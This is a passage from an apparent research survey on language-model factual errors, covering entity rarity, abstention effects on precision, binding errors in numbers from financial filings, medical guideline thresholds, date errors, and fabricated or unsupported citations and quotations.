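Ordinary factual precision has the opposite problem, because it leaves out refusals. Zhao, Goyal and colleagues therefore also compared five models on only the subjects that all five had written about. The table shows four of these models.

| Model | Subjects it wrote about | Precision, all its texts | Precision, shared subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 72.6% | 93.4% | 93.7% |
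| Claude 3 Opus | 84.2% | 92.1% | 93.4% |
| GPT-4o | 95.5% | 92.3% | 95.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 96.9% | 88.8% | 93.7% |

Haiku had the highest precision over all its texts, but on the shared subjects GPT-4o was more accurate and GPT-3.5 matched Haiku. This suggests that Haiku's lead came from declining to write about difficult subjects.

The table also implies that subjects at least one model avoided were much harder for the models that did write about them. The paper reports 5,891 shared subjects, but Haiku's response rate implies that it wrote about only some 5,750, so the true number must be a little lower. With either number, GPT-3.5's precision on the remaining subjects is about 73% or 74%, some 20 points below its precision on the shared ones, and GPT-4o's is about 83%.

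Abstention can even reverse how topics rank by accuracy. Among the five largest categories, accuracy on people was the lowest for GPT-3.5 (80.1%) but the highest for Haiku (94.4%). A checker who relied on Haiku's figures would give biographies the lowest priority, although they would come first based on GPT-3.5's figures.

A model can also abstain within a text by leaving out details. *Beyond Questions* measured this for 20 models in September and October 2026, using lists of facts about 500 subjects with substantial Wikipedia articles. GPT-5 Nano had a precision of 82.7% but covered only 8.9% of the facts in the reference sources. GPT-5.4 covered 26.4% with a precision of 67.1%, and Gemini 3 Flash covered 34.9% with a precision of 39.3%. High precision may therefore come partly from saying little, although these models differ in many other ways. If a model writes less about obscure people,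 comparing precision alone will understate the harm from rarity.

### Rarity in newer models

Rarity still affected precision in Llama 3.1 70B, a model from 2024. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) used Min and colleagues' frequency groups and found that the model's biographies of rare and very rare people had substantially lower precision than those of frequently mentioned people.

For newer models, the result depends on how the checker treats claims without evidence. *LLMpedia* (2026) covers encyclopedia articles written by three models and averaging 739 to 885 words. One comparison used 1,000 subjects that all three models had written about, and another apparently used 1,000 subjects drawn separately for each model. Wikipedia covered 94% of the shared subjects but 71% to 72% of the others, so the others were probably more obscure. In the table, "settled claims" apparently means claims that the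 evidence either confirmed or contradicted.

| Model | True claims, shared subjects | True claims, separate subjects | True among settled claims, shared | True among settled claims, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 78.6% | 98.5% | 97.8% |
| DeepSeek | 85.8% | 77.6% | 96.1% | 95.5% |
| Llama 70B | 79.1% | 64.5% | 95.2% | 94.1% |

The share of claims confirmed as true was 8 to 15 points lower for the separate subjects, but among settled claims the difference was about one point at most. For obscure subjects, the models may have invented more claims that no source contradicts, or written true statements that Wikipedia lacks.

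A check against the wider web gives some support to the second possibility. It confirmed 57.6% of claims and contradicted 0.6% in GPT-5-mini's articles on subjects without a Wikipedia page. The figures were almost the same for a random sample of its articles, at 56.5% and 0.7%. But the check could not settle about 42% of the claims in either group. It also found no usable evidence for 28% of the subjects without a Wikipedia page, and those subjects are probably the most obscure.

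### When the model can search

PerplexityAI's hand-checked biographies became less accurate for rarer people, even though it uses a search engine and search should help most with rare subjects. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) includes questions about rare entities in its web search test because models often don't retain enough about them.

In Zhao, Goyal and colleagues' study, the systems with search were less sensitive to rare names than those without it. Two of the systems with search, Command R and Command R+, still did worse on subjects without a Wikipedia page. When the researchers turned search off in four systems, three hallucinated more, but Sonar-Large hallucinated less.

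Search systems can fail to find the right text or misreport the text they find. In a sample of 119 unsupported claims by the two Command R models, the system had found the right passage but didn't follow it in 43.7% of cases, and only 4.2% came from retrieving the wrong text. The sample understates search failures because the researchers had removed every subject for which they found no usable web pages.

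*Salient Knowledge Pathways* (2026) kept such subjects and found the opposite. It examined 1,200 failures by a system that uses Wikipedia and Wikidata to answer questions about pictures. The subject was missing from the collection in 26.0% of them, and it was there but the system failed to find it in another 12.1%. The system had the right passage but still answered wrongly in only 8.2%.

That system's accuracy fell from 74.3% for subjects with more than 10,000 monthly page views to 41.2% for those with fewer than 100. The paper attributes this gap to the collection, because a second system had a similar one. The gap could also arise because both systems search poorly for rare names. According to *With Argus Eyes*, a common type of search program works mainly for entities that appeared often in its training data.

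### Obscure facts about famous people

The theory concerns the rarity of facts, but most of the tests sort texts by the rarity of their subjects. Einstein's birthday appears in many places, but what he ate on a particular Tuesday may appear in one letter or nowhere. A famous person probably has more of these rarely mentioned facts than an obscure one, because more people have recorded details of the famous person's life.

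Personal details may often be of this kind, which would help explain why GPT-4o was less accurate about people's personal lives than about their careers. A long biography of a celebrity may therefore contain many claims at risk of being wrong, especially after the model has covered the standard facts.

Counting how often a subject and a detail appear together in training text would help identify such claims, but few checkers could do this because the training text of most commercial models is not public.

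### Choosing a proxy in specialist fields

The usual proxies for a subject's rarity agree only loosely, and *TailNLG* (2026) notes that researchers have no widely accepted definition of a rare entity. In *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (2026), Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues found further problems when they compared measures of rarity for rivers, natural disasters and car models.

Page views are often unavailable. Fewer than 10% of the 426,449 rivers that Braslavski and colleagues found in Wikidata had an English Wikipedia page. Views also vary by language. The correlation between English and Chinese page views was about 0.6 for rivers and cars but only 0.16 for disasters, so an earthquake that looks obscure in one language may be well known in the other.

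Counts of name mentions can also mislead when entities share a name. English Wikipedia has eight Colorado Rivers, and a count would make the smaller ones look familiar even though most of the mentions are about the large one. Braslavski and colleagues found that shared names are more common among less popular entities.

In technical fields, page views might make a frequently mentioned subject look rare. *WILDHALLUCINATIONS* includes HindIII, a laboratory enzyme, and the Bruker Vertex 70V, a scientific instrument. Many research papers may describe such products even though few people look them up on Wikipedia. Counting papers might measure rarity better in these fields, if the model's training text included those papers.

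### What the theory implies for claim types

Dates, identifiers and exact titles are arbitrary in Kalai and Vempala's sense, because no rule determines someone's birthday, a patent's number or the title of a dissertation. Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's dissertation, and all three got the title and year wrong. By contrast, a model that has learned what botanists do can say that a particular botanist studied plants without having read about that person. The theory gives no statistical reason for errors in such claims.

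Many facts lie between these extremes. For example, a person's year of graduation narrows down their year of birth, so a model can make a good guess at the birth year without having seen it. The theorem doesn't cover such cases well, because it assumes that every possible answer is equally likely.

Guesses at more precise details are also more likely to be wrong. A guess at an unknown birthday is wrong 364 times out of 365, and a guess at the month 11 times out of 12, while a guess at the nationality of someone with a Scottish name may well be right. This suggests that a checker should prioritize claims with many plausible alternatives, and check "September 30" before "in the autumn".

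Arbitrariness alone doesn't raise the floor, because a model can memorize arbitrary facts that its training text repeats. Kalai and Vempala therefore argue that article titles should have a low floor. Few titles appear only once, because authors list their articles on CVs and institutional pages, and several indexes copy the entries. A type of claim with a low theoretical floor can still have a high error rate. Invented references are among the best-known errors of language models, and Kalai and Vempala suggest that these may come from other causes, such as a model's limited capacity to store so many facts.

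## Audits of numbers and dates against source records

The theoretical lower bound applies to facts that a model has to recall. A model writing about a company's accounts often has the documents available but can still get a number wrong. It may invent the number, miscopy it, miscalculate it from correct figures, or copy it correctly but attach it to the wrong thing.

GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, made the last of these mistakes when asked how many shares of the video-game company Take-Two Interactive the investment group Point72 held at the end of 2022. The model answered 256, a number that appears in a holdings report. But only one firm in the group held those 256 shares, and the whole group held 2,854,645. A checker who searches the report for "256" will find it and may accept the answer.

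The example comes from a benchmark in *NumTrace* (Zhu, White and colleagues, 2026) that measures how often agents make such binding errors. The researchers call these errors "right number, wrong account".

### How NumTrace checks a number

Zhu and colleagues wrote 540 questions about 2,163 documents, nearly all of them company filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Of these questions, 120 concern the financial statements of 30 large companies, 200 concern pay that the companies' executives have deferred to later years, and 220 concern the shareholdings that investment managers must report on Form 13F.

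Three agents answered every question: Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Each agent wrote up to six search queries, quoted the lines it needed from the results, chose a formula for each answer and wrote a short report with citations. A program then extracted the numbers from the report and applied three checks:

- **Value:** the digits match the number in the cited passage. For a calculated number, the inputs match their sources and the formula gives the stated result.
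- **Binding:** the number belongs to the entity, concept, period, unit and scope that the claim gives. Scope separates, for example, one firm's holding from a group's.
- **Support:** the cited document is an authoritative, current source, and it backs both the number and its meaning.

The 256 shares pass the value check and fail the other two. The agents also made binding errors of other kinds:

| What was wrong | The agent's claim | What the number really was |
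|---|---|---|
| Entity and scope | The Point72 group held 256 shares | One firm's holding; the group held 2,854,645 |
| Concept | ExxonMobil had $4,892 million of debt due within a year | Only the long-term debt due within a year; the total was $4,955 million |
| Period | $7,832 million of Microsoft's long-term debt was due within a year at the end of fiscal 2026 | A figure from a first-quarter report; the year-end figure was $9,227 million |
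| Unit | A JPMorgan executive-pay figure was $0.54 million | $542, in a column printed in dollars |

The last example, a mistake by a factor of 1,000, counts as a binding error rather than a wrong value because the value check ignores scale. Correct arithmetic on the wrong figures also counts as a binding error. For example, when asked how the value of Jefferies Financial Group's three largest positions had changed, DeepSeek correctly calculated the change for Alphabet shares but left out the largest position, a fund that tracks the S&P 500.

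### Right digits, wrong meaning

Depending on the agent, 95.2% to 99.0% of the claims that the program could score passed the value check, and 84.6% to 94.7% passed the binding check. Binding errors made up 67.5% to 81.8% of the claims that failed any check. If correct arithmetic on the wrong figures isn't counted as a binding error, they are still the majority, at 54% to 72%.

The pipeline made some of the other errors unlikely. The agents had to quote a source line for each number they used, which discouraged them from inventing numbers, and a program evaluated their formulas, which prevented most arithmetic errors. An agent writing without these safeguards might invent or miscalculate more numbers.

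A binding error doesn't always make the answer false. In 37 of the 394 cases, the number matched the correct answer. One agent was asked for a limit in Apple's deferred-pay plan for fiscal 2022 and took the 50% figure from the fiscal 2024 statement. Both statements give the same limit, so the answer was still correct.

### Why "numbers" is too broad a type

The share of claims that passed the binding check varied much more between kinds of question than between the two strongest agents.

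| Kind of question | Questions | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial statements | 120 | 98.2% | 99.3% | 92.5% |
| Deferred pay | 200 | 99.0% | 99.7% | 93.7% |
| One manager's holding of one security | 60 | 100% | 100% | 87.8% |
| Holdings before and after a change of reporting unit | 40 | 92.7% | 97.8% | 79.3% |
| A manager's three largest holdings | 60 | 89.7% | 91.7% | 64.2% |
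| A group's total holding | 60 | 48.5% | 41.9% | 43.0% |
| All questions | 540 | 93.8% | 94.7% | 84.6% |

Claude and GPT made no binding errors when they reported one manager's holding, but about half of their claims about group totals failed. Both kinds of number come from the same form and look alike. A checker who treated all numbers alike would spend as much effort on single holdings as on group totals.

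The group questions are 11% of all questions but produced 44% of the binding errors (172 of 394). Without these questions, the share of claims with a binding error falls from 6.2% to 2.7% for Claude and from 5.3% to 1.7% for GPT. DeepSeek's share falls only from 14.9% to 11.3%, because DeepSeek also made many errors about the three largest holdings.

Group totals are difficult because the filing's rules determine which numbers belong together. Firms in a group may file separate reports, and one column lists the other managers that share each position. To get the total, the agent has to find the reports, work out which rows to include and add them up. In half of the 172 errors, the agent gave one firm's holding as the group's total. For example, Claude reported that the Prudential group held 23,240,649 Broadcom shares, which was the holding of one firm in the group, Jennison Associates. The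 group held 28,526,203.

In 24 of the 60 group questions, no other firm's shares counted in that quarter, so the main firm's own holding was the correct total. An agent that always ignored the rest of the group would be right on 40% of the questions. The agents may have done little better than this, since 42% to 49% of claims passed, although that is a share of claims rather than questions.

Incomplete search results could also explain some of the errors. Zhu and colleagues ran template queries through the same search tool and retrieved all the passages needed for 57% of all questions, but for only 10% of questions about the three largest holdings. DeepSeek declined to give 3.3% of the requested answers, while Claude and GPT declined about 17% to 18%. DeepSeek's higher error rate may therefore come partly from answering without having found the evidence.

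The group results are also uncertain because they cover only nine usable groups. When Zhu and colleagues accounted for this, the 95% interval for GPT's pass rate ran from 22% to 64%. Each agent answered each question only once, all three worked in the same fixed pipeline, and an expert's review of a sample found that the scoring program made mistakes. These limits make the exact rates unreliable, but they can't easily explain a gap of 50 points between one firm's holding and a group's total.

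The questions were designed to target numbers that are easy to misread, and each report contained only about three or four numerical claims. The results therefore don't give the error rate for a typical long report.

### Numbers in investment memos

Investment memos are closer to the long texts a checker would need to sort. In *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation*, Luo, Gong and colleagues (2026) had four agents write 1,440 memos on 30 companies over 12 quarters. Each memo had seven sections and 900 to 1,200 words, excluding a table of key figures. For each memo, the agent received the company's official documents for that quarter. A program then compared 77,272 claims from the memos with those documents.

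The program marked a claim as refuted only if matching evidence directly contradicted it. It marked 1.2% to 1.8% of claims as refuted, depending on the agent.

| Agent | Claims | Refuted | Wrong value | Wrong growth calculation | Wrongly "not disclosed" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5.5) | 22,757 | 402 | 245 | 25 | 132 |
| Claude Code (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 17,920 | 229 | 180 | 49 | 0 |
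| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 17,416 | 204 | 179 | 25 | 0 |
| Qwen3.8-flash | 19,179 | 228 | 170 | 56 | 2 |

Wrong values make up 61% to 88% of the refuted claims. This category probably includes binding errors, where a real figure is attached to the wrong item, as well as miscopied numbers. If a memo gives the operating cash flow as the free cash flow, the program compares it with the reported free cash flow and records a wrong value. An investment practitioner who read some of the memos closely found this confusion, along with figures taken from the adjacent row of a table, but was collecting examples, so the review doesn't show how common these errors are.

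The last column contains an error that a checker looking only at figures would miss, because the claim has no number in it. Codex reported in three sections of a memo on Home Depot that the company had not disclosed its comparable sales growth, although the earnings release gave it as 0.8%.

Repeated mistakes like this one may explain why Codex's errors were bunched together. Only 37% of its memos contained a refuted claim, and those memos averaged three each. At its error rate of 1.77% of claims, about 68% of memos would have contained at least one if the errors were independent. For the other agents, the same calculation gives 43% to 47%, not far above the observed 40% to 41%. An error in a Codex memo is therefore a stronger reason to check the rest of it than an error in another agent's memo.

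The three kinds of error in the table account for every refuted claim. The program apparently refuted no claim for misstating a cause or a strategy, perhaps because such claims are harder to contradict with a line from a filing. It also left 5% to 11% of each agent's claims unresolved. According to Luo and colleagues, these can include claims about events after the reporting period, which the documents don't contradict. So the true error rate could be well above 2%, and numbers could make up a smaller share of the errors than they do in the table.

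Human reviewers checked 200 claims that the program had refuted and confirmed 188 of the refutations. The paper doesn't report how many errors they found among the claims the program had verified, because its text still has placeholders for those counts.

### Shifted limits in cardiology answers

Medical guidelines contain many numerical limits, and a small error in one can matter for treatment. Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, studied such errors with 160 questions on four European Society of Cardiology guidelines. GPT-5.4 wrote answers of six or seven sentences from memory. GPT-4.1 mini, a smaller OpenAI model, split the answers into claims and compared each with passages from the guidelines.

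To find out what this automatic checker missed, a doctor reviewed 100 claims that it had accepted, without seeing the verdicts. Five were wrong:

- Two answers defined an episode of rapid beating in the heart's upper chambers as at least 175 beats per minute, where the guideline has 170.
- One gave a target range for blood pressure that left out 130 mmHg, although the guideline's range includes it.
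- One raised a recommendation from Class IIa to Class I, the strongest grade.
- One widened the conditions under which exercise counts as low-risk and added genotypes to them.

Each of the five errors changed a limit, grade or condition from the guidelines rather than inventing one. Three were wrong numbers, but two of those were the same mistake in different answers.

The 100 claims were not a simple random sample. They included all 11 claims that a second model had disputed out of 300 accepted ones, and 89 drawn at random from the other 289. Three of the 11 disputed claims were wrong, compared with two of the 89. Weighting the two groups by their true sizes gives an error rate of

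(289 ÷ 300) × (2 ÷ 89) + (11 ÷ 300) × (3 ÷ 11) = 3.2%

with a 95% confidence interval of 0.7% to 6.7%. Disagreement between the models was a strong warning sign in this sample, but the 27% error rate among disputed claims rests on three errors.

Selection may partly explain the absence of inventions. The checker accepted a claim when a guideline passage seemed to support it. An invented recommendation would seldom have such a passage, whereas a limit of 175 is close enough to the real one to be accepted. Masimov and colleagues confirmed 59 distinct errors among the claims the checker rejected, and in six of these the text cited a part of the guideline for something it doesn't contain.

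Of those 59 errors, 25 (42%) were wrong limits, doses or other numerical boundaries. Another 14 changed the strength or direction of a recommendation, eight gave the wrong class or level of evidence, and six applied a correct statement to the wrong group of patients. These are shares of the errors, not error rates. The prompt asked for specific thresholds and classes, so the answers probably contained many numerical claims.

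Masimov and colleagues think the model tends to recall a value from an older guideline, a neighboring threshold or a similar class of patient. If so, many of these mistakes are binding errors made from memory. In some rejected claims, the model had followed a different edition of the guideline, much as the financial agents took figures from the wrong year. But the researchers didn't trace where each wrong number came from, and one doctor made all the clinical judgments.

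Wrong numbers often look plausible in other collections too. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (2026) examined 375 wrong answers to questions with numerical answers and found that most had the same number of digits as the right answer. These errors came from a model prompted to make them, so they may differ from errors that arise naturally. The JPMorgan example shows that a model can also be wrong by a factor of 1,000.

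Small deviations are also hard for programs to detect. The detector in *FinGround* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026), a system that checks financial answers, found only 71.4% of wrong values within 5% of the correct value. The difference between 170 and 175 beats per minute, about 3%, falls within that range.

### Date errors

Questions about company filings usually give the date, and the agent errs by using a figure from another period. Such errors made up 13% of the binding errors in Zhu and colleagues' benchmark, while 64% confused one concept with another. A checker has to compare each figure's period with the period in the claim, even if every date in the text is correct.

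When a model recalls dates from memory, it can attach a real date to the wrong event. *FactNet* (2026) tested models with 2,000 short factual questions and found that 28% of the wrong answers involved substitutions such as a date of death for a date of birth. Because the substituted date is still connected to the person, a search for the name and date together could seem to confirm the error.

GPT-4o was wrong on 34.2% of the English questions about dates and periods, 31.7% of those about people and organizations, 16.5% of those about quantities and 12.8% of those about places. The error rate for dates was about twice that for quantities, which is another reason not to combine the two in one group.

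The high rate for dates fits the idea that facts with many plausible alternatives are easier to get wrong. The lower rate for quantities doesn't fit, because a quantity has at least as many possible wrong values. The study balanced its questions only by type of fact and language, so the quantities may have concerned better-known subjects. It also used single questions rather than long texts, and GPT-4o dates from 2024.

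*Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) reports that, in conversations with real users, 60% of answers about dates, times and calendars contained hallucinations, as did 60% of answers to mathematical and number problems, compared with 31.4% of all answers. The rates are grouped by the topic of the question, not the type of claim, and a wrong answer to a calendar question may result from faulty reasoning about time. The collection has 400 conversations on more than ten topics, so each topic's rate is probably based on a few dozen conversations at most.

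Dates also matter to a checker because there are so many of them. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) found that dates, people and organizations were the most common kinds of entity in long answers by Llama 3.1 8B, so even an average error rate would produce many wrong dates. The count includes both correct and wrong dates, so it doesn't show how often dates are wrong.

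### Numbers, dates and names in the same texts

There appears to be no comparison of error rates for numbers and names in the same long texts written by a current model, which would help fact-checkers decide whether to check numbers before names. The closest substitutes use older models, short answers or claim types that don't separate dates from other claims.

In the hand-checked ChatGPT biographies from 2023, numbers were wrong only slightly more often than nouns and proper nouns. Yeh and colleagues also found that words outside named entities were wrong 18.2% of the time, while the rate for named entities was often above 30%. This gap is larger than the one between numbers and nouns, so the biographies are clearer evidence for checking specific details first than for checking numbers first.

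Guo and colleagues report hallucination rates for claims in financial answers by GPT-4o and GPT-3.5. They counted a claim as hallucinated if the evidence contradicted it or if there was no relevant evidence.

| Type of claim | Hallucinated |
|---|---|
| Calculated figure, such as a ratio or margin | 28.4% |
| Comparison between companies or periods | 22.1% |
| Specific value | 19.7% |
| Reference to a regulation | 8.3% |

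Calculated figures were about 1.4 times as likely to fail as values the model could copy. In the investment memos, however, wrong growth calculations made up only 6% to 25% of the refuted claims. The two results are compatible if the memos contained far fewer calculated figures than copied ones. The agents in the memo study were also newer and may calculate better.

The memo data could provide part of the missing comparison. Luo and colleagues recorded a type and a section for every claim, and a manual check found the type correct in 91% of 500 cases. Dividing the refuted claims of each type by all claims of that type would give error rates for four models from 2026. The types are current values, comparisons, calculated changes, causes and guidance, so dates and names have no separate category. The rates for causes and guidance would look too low if the program rarely recognizes errors in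 them.

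## Audits of citations and quotations

To check a figure in an investment memo, a checker opens the company's filing. A citation should direct the checker to the right document, so a wrong citation also makes its sentence harder to check.

A citation contains several claims. Suppose the biography of Edda Marwick, the invented botanist, ended a sentence with the reference "Baird, J. (1924), *Letters from Rum*". The reference implies that the book exists, that Baird wrote it, that it appeared in 1924 and that it supports the sentence. A quotation implies that someone made a statement, that these were the words and that the named person was the speaker. Each of these claims can be wrong by itself, so two studies of "citation errors" may measure different things.

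### How citations and quotations fail

The table lists six kinds of failure. The example of wrong authors comes from *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of references in computing-education papers. The other five examples come from *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), in which the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, studied AI assistants' answers to questions about the news.

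| Failure | Example | What the checker must do |
|---|---|---|
| The source doesn't exist | ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini gave the Norwegian broadcaster NRK plausible links to pages that didn't exist | Look up the link or title |
| The source exists, but some details are wrong | A paper's real title and venue, with the wrong authors | Compare every detail with a catalogue record |
| The source exists but doesn't support the claim | Gemini said that US tariffs covered "fentanyl-related items", but the cited page describes a penalty for inaction on trafficking | Read the source |
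| The quotation is invented | Perplexity made up a statement by Birmingham City Council about a strike | Search for the words and read the cited source |
| The quotation is altered | Perplexity ended a quotation with the words that EU membership criteria "remain unmet", but the original says they are not up for negotiation | Compare the wording |
| The quotation has the wrong speaker | ChatGPT credited Ukraine's president with a minister's words about a minerals deal | Find the passage and see who is speaking |

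A quick look-up will usually expose a source that doesn't exist. It will also expose wrong citation details if the checker compares all of them and not just the title, but it can't show whether the source supports the claim. Searching for a quotation's exact words can expose an invented or altered quotation, but not a misattributed one, because the words are real.

A failed look-up doesn't prove that a source is invented, because the source may be old, very new or missing from the databases. *Testing Our Foundations* started with 464 suspicious references and confirmed only 30 (6%) as hallucinated. Some of the other 434 may also have been invented, because the paper counted only references with details that could be proved false.

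A claim can be wrong even when its citation passes all these checks. In 2025, Copilot stated that a bird-flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, citing a real but outdated BBC article from 2006. The financial agents made a similar mistake when they used figures from the wrong period.

### References that models supply on request

*Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) tested models without web search. The share of fabricated references ranged from 10.2% to 98.4% across models. The five models released in 2026 gave a fabricated reference in 35.3% of their responses and got every checked detail right in 31.8%.

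The remaining 32.9% are presumably real publications with at least one wrong detail, plus any refusals. If the five models never refused, confirming that each publication exists would catch about 52% of the faulty references (35.3% out of 68.2%). A checker would have to compare the details to find the rest.

Refusals also affect the comparison between models. Two of the 26 models refused a substantial share of the requests, and their refusals cited a lack of reliable details. If a model refuses half of all requests and fabricates half of the references it gives, its fabrication rate is 25% per response but 50% per reference. The per-reference rate is more useful to someone checking a finished text, who sees only the references.

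Most of the real references had the right journal and year. The errors were typically in the list of authors, where the models gave the correct first author and invented the others. A checker who compares only the first author and year, as given in a short citation such as "Smith et al., 2021", would therefore miss the most common error.

A review in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) found that titles are consistently the most accurate field of real citations and DOIs (digital object identifiers, the permanent codes for publications) the least accurate. Volume and page numbers are also error-prone in all models. This fits the idea that arbitrary facts are hard to recall, since nothing in a paper's content determines its DOI or page numbers.

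Titles may appear highly accurate partly because of how researchers sort the references. They often need the title to identify the publication a model meant. If the title is wrong, they may find no match and count the reference as fabricated, which removes it from the comparison of fields. The remaining titles would then look accurate even if the model often got titles wrong.

The share of references that fail a check also depends on how many fields are checked, which the same review found ranges from three to more than seven. If each field had an independent 5% chance of being wrong, 14% of references would fail a check of three fields and 30% would fail a check of seven. Studies also differ in whether they call a reference hallucinated after one wrong field, after several or according to a weighted score, so the computing paper with the right title but the wrong authors would count as invented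 in one study and as real but with errors in another.

Because of these differences, the review's range of 18% to 95% for fabrication in earlier work can't serve as a baseline for measuring progress. The biomedical study used one method for all its models and still found an equally wide range, so differences in method can't be the only reason the rates vary so much.

Asking a model for references may also be a poor test of how it cites in a long report. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) notes that earlier studies always asked for citations, so they could not show how often models add them unasked. It tests ten commercial models in four academic fields, running each prompt three times, and includes a control condition that doesn't request citations. A model that must supply ten references on a narrow topic has to keep citing after it runs out of publications it knows well, but it might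 cite only those publications if it could choose when to cite.

*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* also argues that nobody can reliably predict which models, fields or styles of prompt will produce more invented references. A checker therefore can't assume that references in medicine, for example, are less likely to be invented than references in history.

In the biomedical study, models that fabricated a reference rarely reused any part of the fabrications already circulating in published papers, so a list of known fakes would be of little use.

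### Invented references in published papers

Audits of published papers measure something else: the invented references that remain after authors, reviewers and editors have had a chance to remove them.

*Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) analyzes 100 probably hallucinated references in papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. GPTZero, a Canadian maker of AI-detection software, scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 accepted papers. Its program flagged references that it couldn't find through web search, academic databases or identifiers, and human experts then judged whether each was probably hallucinated. The 100 references came from 53 papers (1.1% of those scanned), each read by three to five reviewers.

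These references were clustered in 53 papers. If 100 invented references were scattered at random over 4,841 papers, they would fall in about 99. Invented references in computing education were also clustered. One 2025 paper contained seven of the 30, and seven papers in the 2026 proceedings of SIGCSE TS, a conference in that field, contained another 17. This is probably because authors who paste in one reference from a model without checking it do the same with others. A checker who finds one invented reference should therefore check every reference in the document.

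*BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* reports that the invented references at NeurIPS each had errors in several bibliographic fields. That would make them easier to detect than a real reference with one invented coauthor. But GPTZero's program looked for references it couldn't verify, so it may have missed many with a single wrong detail.

Other audits suggest that the problem is growing. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examined every paper from 2024 and 2025 at three conferences on language processing (ACL, NAACL and EMNLP) and found that nearly 300 contained at least one invented reference. Half of these appeared at EMNLP 2025, the most recent of the conferences. At SIGCSE TS, confirmed cases rose from three in the 2025 proceedings to 17 in 2026.

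The largest audit, *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026), covers 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. It gives a conservative estimate of 146,932 hallucinated citations in 2025. That equals 0.13% of 111 million, but the 111 million include references from other years, so the share for 2025 must be higher if the estimate covers the same collection of papers.

These figures are not error rates for models, because human authors found most of the references without one. If models invented 35% of the references they supplied and authors did not check them, an invented share of 0.13% would mean that about one reference in 270 came from a model. If that rose to one in 135, the share would double with no change in the models' accuracy. The rise in invented references may therefore be due more to wider use of models and authors' carelessness than to any change in the models.

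*LLM hallucinations in the wild* found that false references disproportionately credit men and already prominent scholars. The people falsely credited in the computing example were also well known in their field. This limits how much rarity can help a checker, because a reference with famous names looks like a claim about a familiar subject, although the publication may not exist.

### Real sources that don't support the claim

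A citation can lead to a real page that doesn't support the claim. Min and colleagues found that citations were no sign of accuracy in PerplexityAI's biographies, so they remarked that commercial systems with search and citations may be less reliable than people expect. But they counted only whether a sentence had a citation, not whether the cited page supported it.

Wu and colleagues (2025) used SourceCheckup, a program that splits medical answers into statements and checks whether the cited sources support each one. They tested seven models on 800 questions. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of answers were not fully supported by their sources. Even for GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements were unsupported, and nearly half of the answers were not fully supported.

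The two figures for GPT-4o imply that unsupported statements are concentrated in some of its answers, unless most answers were only two statements long. If each statement independently had a 30% chance of being unsupported, only 17% of five-statement answers would be fully supported, but slightly more than half of GPT-4o's answers were. Finding one unsupported statement is therefore a reason to check the rest of the answer.

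In the EBU and BBC study, journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries evaluated answers to news questions from the free versions of four assistants, without knowing which assistant had written each one. The main results come from 30 questions that audiences had asked, such as "Is Türkiye in the EU?" Each prompt also included an instruction to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible. The assistants wrote the answers in May and June 2025, and the journalists rated 2,709 of them. A problem counted as significant if it had a material effect, for example if an inaccuracy could mislead the reader.

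| Assistant | Answers | Significant sourcing problems | Significant factual inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 678 | 24% | 20% |
| Copilot | 675 | 15% | 18% |
| Gemini | 675 | 72% | 14% |
| Perplexity | 681 | 15% | 16% |
| All | 2,709 | 31% | 17% |

(The last column leaves out the accuracy of quotations, which the journalists rated separately. Including it raises the total from 17% to 20%.)

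Gemini had by far the most sourcing problems but the fewest factual inaccuracies. Four assistants are too few to establish a general relationship, but the result agrees with Min and colleagues' remark. Poor citations make an answer hard to check but don't necessarily make it less accurate.

Gemini wrote a quarter of the answers but accounted for 57% of the sourcing problems, about 2.3 times its share of the answers. Without Gemini's answers, the overall rate of sourcing problems would fall from 31% to 18%.

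These percentages count answers with no sources as sourcing problems, so they aren't error rates for citations. Gemini gave no link to a specific page in 42% of its answers. In 54%, it made a vague or wrong attribution, such as "according to RTVE and other sources", and then linked to a different outlet or to nothing. None of the other assistants did this in more than 4% of answers. The study suggests that Gemini may have named the broadcaster without finding an article because the prompt told it to use the broadcaster's sources. If so, a prompt without that instruction might produce a much lower rate.

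All four assistants sometimes cited real pages that didn't contain the claim. ChatGPT gave the Swiss broadcaster SRF a detailed answer about China's exports and cited two sources, but neither contained many of the numbers. Perplexity found nothing on a Georgian broadcaster's website about whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, and concluded that, according to the broadcaster, he had not. A checker can't catch a mistake like Perplexity's by searching for a matching passage, because none exists.

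The number of citations is also a poor guide to how many sources an answer used. Perplexity listed nine pages from the Belgian broadcaster VRT in an answer about the renaming of the Gulf of Mexico but referred to only three of them. The others included articles on first-class train seats and an outbreak of mumps. The Finnish broadcaster Yle called such references "ceremonial citations".

The broadcasters' quality control may have made the rates too low. Project teams reviewed the significant problems journalists reported and could remove any that lacked clear evidence. The study doesn't describe a similar review of answers that a journalist had passed. In the medical study by Cecil and Freedman, single readers missed about four in five faulty sections, so a review of the passed answers might have found many more problems.

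### Altered and invented quotations

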